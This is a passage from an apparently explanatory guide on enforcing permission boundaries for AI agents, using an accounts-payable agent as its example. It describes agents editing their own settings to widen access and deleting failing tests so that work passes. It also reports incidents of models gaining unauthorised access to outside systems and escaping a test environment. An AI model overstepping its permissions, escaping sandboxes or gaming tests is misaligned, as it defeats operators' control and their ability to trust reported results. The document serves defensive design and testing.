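The policy file is only one of the things that set the agent's limits or reveal whether it kept to them.

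| Protected object | What an agent could do by changing it | Suitable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Policy files | Raise its payment limit | A finance manager, with a second approver |
| Credentials | Give itself a broader role | Whoever administers the accounting system |
| Approval settings | Turn off a prompt or name itself as approver | An administrator outside the agent's project |
| Logs | Remove evidence of a forbidden payment | A separate logging service that only adds entries |
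| Tests and success criteria | Make unfinished work count as done | The person who accepts the work |

Coding agents' settings are often ordinary files, so an agent that can edit files may be able to loosen its own restrictions. Anthropic warns about turning off Claude Code's file restrictions while letting sandboxed commands run without approval. A command could then edit `~/.claude/settings.json` or a script that the computer runs at start-up, and gain wider access the next time. For this reason, Claude Code doesn't let a project's own settings files turn off the file restrictions. Codex makes its `.codex` settings folder read-only inside the workspace, along with `.git`, which contains the project's history.

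Less obvious files can also act as rules. In Anthropic's example, a user lets `docker compose` run outside the sandbox. Even if the agent cannot change the sandbox, it can write the file that specifies what Docker starts, then have Docker run it with the user's full access. The protected area must therefore include any file whose instructions a more privileged program will follow. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets the agent edit a project but only read `.devcontainer`, the folder that configures its development container. The profile also blocks `.env` files, which often contain passwords.

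Credentials need protection against reading as well as editing, as the PocketOS incident showed. Codex's cloud version provides secrets while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code has a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading specified credential files and removes chosen passwords from their environment. Both approaches require somebody to know where the secrets are, but the PocketOS token was in a file unrelated to the task.

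Jin and colleagues list repudiation among the threats to agent software, meaning that nobody can establish which tool call caused a failure. A log doesn't solve this problem if the agent can edit it, so logs should leave the agent's machine as soon as possible. Codex can send records of prompts, approval decisions and tool results to a company's own collector, but this function is off by default.

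Tests are harder to protect because coding agents often have good reason to change them. An agent that can't fix a fault might delete the test that detects it, and the remaining tests would all pass. The accounts-payable contract has a similar weakness, because its test of success covers only open invoices. If the agent could mark invoices as closed, it could pass without preparing any payments. The agent's list of writable fields therefore has to exclude invoice status. For code, the company can keep its acceptance tests where the agent can't change them and let the agent add other tests.

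Change control lets the agent propose changes to its rules without being able to make them. It can propose a new payment limit as a pull request, but the policy's owner approves the change, and a separate program installs it with a credential that the agent doesn't hold. The owner can use the formal comparison described earlier to check whether the new policy allows anything that the old one blocked. The company may require two approvers for a change that loosens the rules, but only one if the change just tightens them. Requiring approval slows urgent changes, so the company needs an emergency procedure that only people can use.

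Somebody must still be able to change the rules, and that person's account is as sensitive as the rules. Claude Code lets administrators set central rules that a project's files can't loosen. But if an administrator runs the agent on her own computer without a sandbox, its commands run with her access, which may include access to those central rules. She should change them from a separate account, and preferably a separate machine.

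## Where permission boundaries fail

A permission boundary can fail even when its policy engine works correctly. The engine only applies the rules it has to the calls it receives, so it can't prevent failures caused by a wrong rule, a call that bypasses it, or a call whose description doesn't match what it does. People also weaken boundaries by leaving old permissions in place or granting broad ones to get work done.

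### A correct check of the wrong contract

The accounts-payable contract covers open invoices. Suppose the accounting software also counts disputed invoices as open, and nobody considered this when writing the rules. The agent then prepares payments the company is disputing, such as those for goods that arrived broken. The gateway allows them all because the amount, currency and account pass its checks.

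The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber-security and intelligence agency, describes a real agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's task. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. A contract that let such an agent "change bookings" would permit the removal unless it also specified whose bookings.

Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary can't repair an owner's policy that is valid but mistaken. The gateway logs the resulting calls as ordinary permitted ones, so the mistake shows up later, in drafts that the clerk rejects or payments that suppliers return. If the clerk records a reason for each rejection, five entries of "invoice in dispute" in a week will point to the missing rule. When an agent releases routine payments itself, there are no such rejections. The company then has to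 examine a sample of permitted calls, including calls that are harmful only in combination and answers that let someone infer hidden data.

Bhattarai and Vu recommend starting with conservative policy templates and extending them as simulated attacks expose gaps. The company can also run a proposed rule against last month's calls and review the ones whose result would change. A finance manager can judge a list of 40 newly blocked invoices more easily than the rule itself.

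### A path that no check covers

The gateway checks tool calls, but an agent can receive and pass on information in other ways. Baracaldo lists other places where policies may have to apply, including the conversation with the user, the program around the model and the agent's memory.

Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a research group sharing an agent that learns its users' preferred methods and saves them in a common "playbook", including one scientist's settings for crystallography experiments. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished research. A check on database queries wouldn't have prevented this, because the information came from the agent's memory.

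Checks can also differ between types of input. A filter that reads only text will miss an instruction in a picture, so a company that screens the text of emailed invoices may leave scanned ones unchecked.

To find paths the gateway doesn't cover, the company can compare the gateway's log with the accounting system's. Every draft created with the agent's credential should match a permitted call in the gateway's log, and a draft without a match must have come by another route. The comparison should include reads, which don't change the records, but it won't catch an agent that uses someone else's login.

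If only the gateway holds the credential, a call that bypasses the gateway has no credential and fails. Memory needs separate rules. Bhattarai and Vu's design labels what the agent stores and by default blocks saving it where other users can read it. Baracaldo recommends fixed checkpoints, called hooks, wherever a policy has to apply. Linux uses the same method, with its kernel calling a security module at critical points in the code.

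### The connector misdescribes the action

The policy engine checks the connector's description of an action, which may differ from the action that runs. This happened in an experiment by Millstone and colleagues, whose boundary narrows an agent's query by adding conditions. In 116 of the 852 planned trials that used both prompt rules and the boundary, the simulated company systems didn't evaluate the combined query properly and used a fallback. In 65 of these trials, the fallback broadened a filter, so the search covered more than the policy had approved. In the other 51, it lost the sort order, which can change which records the agent receives when the boundary limits their number.

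Leaving out all 116 trials barely changes the estimates given earlier:

| Effect of the boundary, in percentage points | All trials | Without the 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in trace failures | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| Gain in safe-useful completion, first judge | 21.8 | 21.4 |
| Gain in safe-useful completion, second judge | 19.1 | 18.2 |

The fault therefore doesn't explain the boundary's success. Even in the faulty trials, Millstone and colleagues observed no protected data entering an agent's context. Either the later filtering and masking steps removed it from the response, or the broader searches happened not to return any. A boundary that only narrowed queries would have depended on the second possibility.

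Millstone and colleagues had tested their software before the experiment, but only on supported paths, which didn't include the fallback. They say their production connectors refuse a query they can't combine correctly, but offer no test results for this.

Connectors can also make a write more harmful by restricting it. For example, an agent may send an update with a new note and a new due date, and the gateway may remove the date because the agent is allowed to change only notes. This works if the accounting system leaves missing fields unchanged, but if it treats them as empty, the update erases the existing due date. Lowering a number can also increase risk. A cap of 5,000 euros makes a payment safer, but a cap of two days on the waiting period before payment leaves less time to stop fraud.

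An engineer can detect such errors by sending known requests through the connector to a trial copy of the real system and comparing the resulting changes with those assumed in the rule. To reduce them, the connector should reject anything it can't translate with certainty, including fields it doesn't recognise. Millstone and colleagues also want a named owner to release the descriptions of a tool's fields together with the policy and review them whenever a field's meaning changes.

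### Permissions that outlive the job

In March, the finance manager raises the agent's limit from 5,000 to 8,000 euros for a builder renovating the office. The work ends in May, but the exception stays because it causes no trouble. After a few years of such exceptions, the 5,000-euro limit may no longer apply to most of the large suppliers.

Unused permissions are common. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) examined 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers. The workers used 4 per cent of these permissions over 90 days, and 31 per cent of workers could modify or delete sensitive data. Oso sells software for controlling agents' permissions, and its 4 per cent figure probably overstates how many permissions are unneeded. According to SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, users who took any action used 17 per cent of their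 permissions. Some permissions are also necessary but rarely used, such as the one for closing the annual accounts.

Automated processes also have excess permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a finding that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

Agents may use such excess permissions even without an attack. *FORTIS* (2026) tested which tools agents choose when several would do. Some models tended to choose tools with fewer required arguments, and some treated a request about several items as needing a tool with access to all of them. Such an agent might use a bulk-editing tool to add a note to five invoices instead of changing them one by one. *SkillScope* (2026) looked for similar problems in published skills for agents. Of the 16,743 user tasks in its test, 7,033 (42 per cent)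 triggered actions with more privilege than the task required.

Comparing granted permissions with used ones every quarter will reveal some that could be removed, though somebody has to recognise which are needed for annual tasks. Putting an end date on every exception means it expires without anyone having to remember it. If a temporarily raised limit for paying a builder expires on 31 May and the work runs late, the drawback is a delayed payment.

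Revoking a permission may also require changes to what the agent remembers. Baracaldo describes ShieldAgent, a guard system that stores past interactions labelled as safe and uses them as examples when it plans new ones. She warns that this can be a problem after someone loses access, for instance by leaving the company.

### Limits so tight that people work around them

Parkinson and colleagues use a coding assistant to show how narrow permissions can lead to broad ones. A user asks it to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, which requires only two read-only tools and a token limited to reading that repository. But the next task is to fix a failing build, which needs write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. The user may get tired of changing tokens and create a broad classic token instead. The assistant then has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write,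 in every repository the user can access.

In an accounts department, a clerk may eventually lend an agent her login if the gateway keeps blocking valid invoices for 5,200 euros. Repeated refusals of the same legitimate action are an early warning of this workaround, and agent activity under a staff login shows that it has begun. Asking for approval each time is a poor remedy, because people who see many prompts approve nearly all of them.

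Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege" as an alternative. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, B, and can request more within an envelope, V, that its owner has set in advance, so B ⊆ V. Extra permissions expire automatically, and holding them uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use, so it can choose one that uses less or give back permissions it no longer needs.

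The cost depends partly on how powerful a permission is. The paper suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The cost also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If P is a set of properties that the agent must never combine, and Π is the set it has acquired in the current session, the multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − |P ∩ Π| / |P|)

Suppose P contains three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change something. An agent with one of these properties has a multiplier of 1.5, and an agent with two has a multiplier of 3. A third would make the multiplier infinite, so the system refuses any request that would add it. The agent keeps a property for the rest of the session even if it gives up the permission, because what it has read is still in its context.

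Nobody has yet tested how well this works. Parkinson and colleagues concede that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget, so software outside the agent has to enforce it. The owner also has to choose the envelope well, since one that is too narrow would bring back the original problem. A simpler version may be enough for the accounts department, with a few time-limited extensions agreed in advance that a clerk can offer instead of her login.

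### Why more capable agents find more gaps

Ordinary accounting software makes only the calls its programmers wrote, so an unprotected route to the payment function can go unnoticed for years. An agent, however, chooses each call based on earlier results, and if one call fails, it may try another. A more capable agent knows more alternatives and can carry out longer sequences of steps.

Even rare discoveries add up. Suppose an agent finds a certain gap once in 20,000 jobs. If the jobs are independent, the chance that it finds the gap at least once in a year of 36,000 invoices is

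1 − (1 − 1/20,000)³⁶'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.83

In three incidents in 2026, AI agents entered systems their operators hadn't meant them to enter. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a government statistics portal in June. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

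The Claude models' task was to break into a simulated target, so the rate of six in 141,006 is weak evidence about agents that pay invoices. More capable models may also be better at recognising when to stop. Of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, only the most recent stopped after concluding that its target was real, but Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. A company that relied on such restraint would also again be letting the model enforce its own limits.

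### Inadequate boundaries or missing ones?

One reading of these events is that permission boundaries can't hold capable agents. The best evidence is the OpenAI escape, in which the models got past a barrier. Cyprus Mail also reports that the agent in the Australian case bypassed restrictions. Detection was also poor. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI didn't notify the government until 10 September.

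The other reading is that the models often had no working boundary to defeat. Anthropic told them in its prompt that they had no internet access, but their machines did, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew. Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around the model) than a failure of alignment. It has an interest in that description, which puts more of the blame on the set-up than on its models, but its account of an open connection supports the description.

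An operator's records can help decide between these readings:

| What the records show | What failed |
|---|---|
| No rule outside the model covered the action | There was no boundary, or the contract had a gap |
| A rule covered the action, but the gateway has no record of the call | The call took an uncovered path |
| The gateway allowed the call under a wrong description | The connector |
| The gateway allowed the call under an accurate description | The rules |
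| The gateway refused the call, but it ran anyway | The enforcement |

If a refused call runs anyway, the boundary itself has failed. A failure is harder to classify when the agent takes a path the boundary doesn't cover. If an ordinary inspection would have found the path, somebody configured the boundary badly. If the path depended on an unknown flaw, as in the OpenAI escape, even a careful operator could have missed it. To check whether a known configuration fault was the only problem, the operator can correct it and repeat the run many times. If the agent still gets through, there was another problem.

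The public evidence on the Australian case doesn't show whether any rule outside the model limited the agent to public files. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", which could be true with or without such a rule. Surveys can't show whether a control failed either. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by the security company Zenity, 53 per cent of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. But an agent with an overly broad login can do that without getting past any control.

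The first reading would still be somewhat persuasive even if every incident turned out to be a misconfiguration. If a leading AI laboratory can overlook an open internet connection, companies with fewer specialists probably will too. A boundary that few people can configure correctly is inadequate in practice. This objection is less serious if testing can find the gaps before an agent does.

### Testing a boundary

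Engineers can start with a set of calls that the gateway must refuse. Each clause of the contract should supply at least one, along with a similar call that must pass. For the payment limit, a payment of 5,000.00 euros should go through and one of 5,000.01 should not. Because the check is deterministic, engineers can send these calls to the gateway without a model and need to run each only once for a given version and recorded state. After a refusal, they should also check the accounting system, because an error message from the gateway doesn't prove that nothing changed.

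Tests with a live agent show which calls it attempts, but they need many repetitions because its behaviour varies. In addition to their limit on wrongly blocked actions, Bhattarai and Vu propose that no forbidden call should run and that the task completion rate should fall by less than 10 per cent. They also turn the findings of simulated attacks into permanent tests, so that a later change can't reopen an old gap unnoticed.

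To find out whether the tests are any good, engineers can put deliberate faults into a copy of the rules and see whether a test fails. Four such faults in the accounts-payable rules might be:

| Deliberate fault | Call that should expose it |
|---|---|
| Raise the limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros | Prepare a payment of 6,000 euros |
| Delete the condition that amounts must be positive | Prepare a payment of −100 euros |
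| Accept any account in the supplier register | Pay invoice 2207 into another supplier's account |
| Remove "create supplier" from the forbidden actions | Create a supplier while a broad permit for finance agents is in force |

The broad permit in the last row is necessary. Without it, default deny would refuse the call even if the ban were missing, so the test would pass despite the fault.

When Millstone and colleagues tested their prototype this way, their tests caught all 23 deliberate faults that changed its behaviour. Two others had no effect on the cases tested. The prototype still went into the experiment with the query fault undetected, because it was in a fallback that the tests never reached. Deliberate faults can show how thorough the tests are only for the parts of the system that they exercise.

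The company therefore also needs a list of every credential, tool, network connection, shared folder and memory store that the agent can reach, with the check that covers each one. Somebody then has to test these paths from the agent's own environment. If a machine should have no internet access, an attempt to load an outside web page from it must fail. Anthropic concluded that it would have found its problem sooner if it had carefully checked all internet access paths beforehand and monitored the logs live.

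These tests lose their value when the system changes, and different changes call for different repeats.

| Change | What it can break | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent may try routes that the old one never tried | Live-agent tests and the inventory |
| New tool or tool version | The connector may misdescribe a field, or a new path may appear | Forbidden calls, connector tests and the inventory |
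| New rule or exception | An older limit may stop applying | Forbidden calls and deliberate faults |

Outside services can change without the company knowing, so the connector tests should also run on a schedule. If a bank's interface starts treating a missing currency as dollars instead of euros, a nightly test payment in the bank's trial system could reveal the change before the next morning's invoices.
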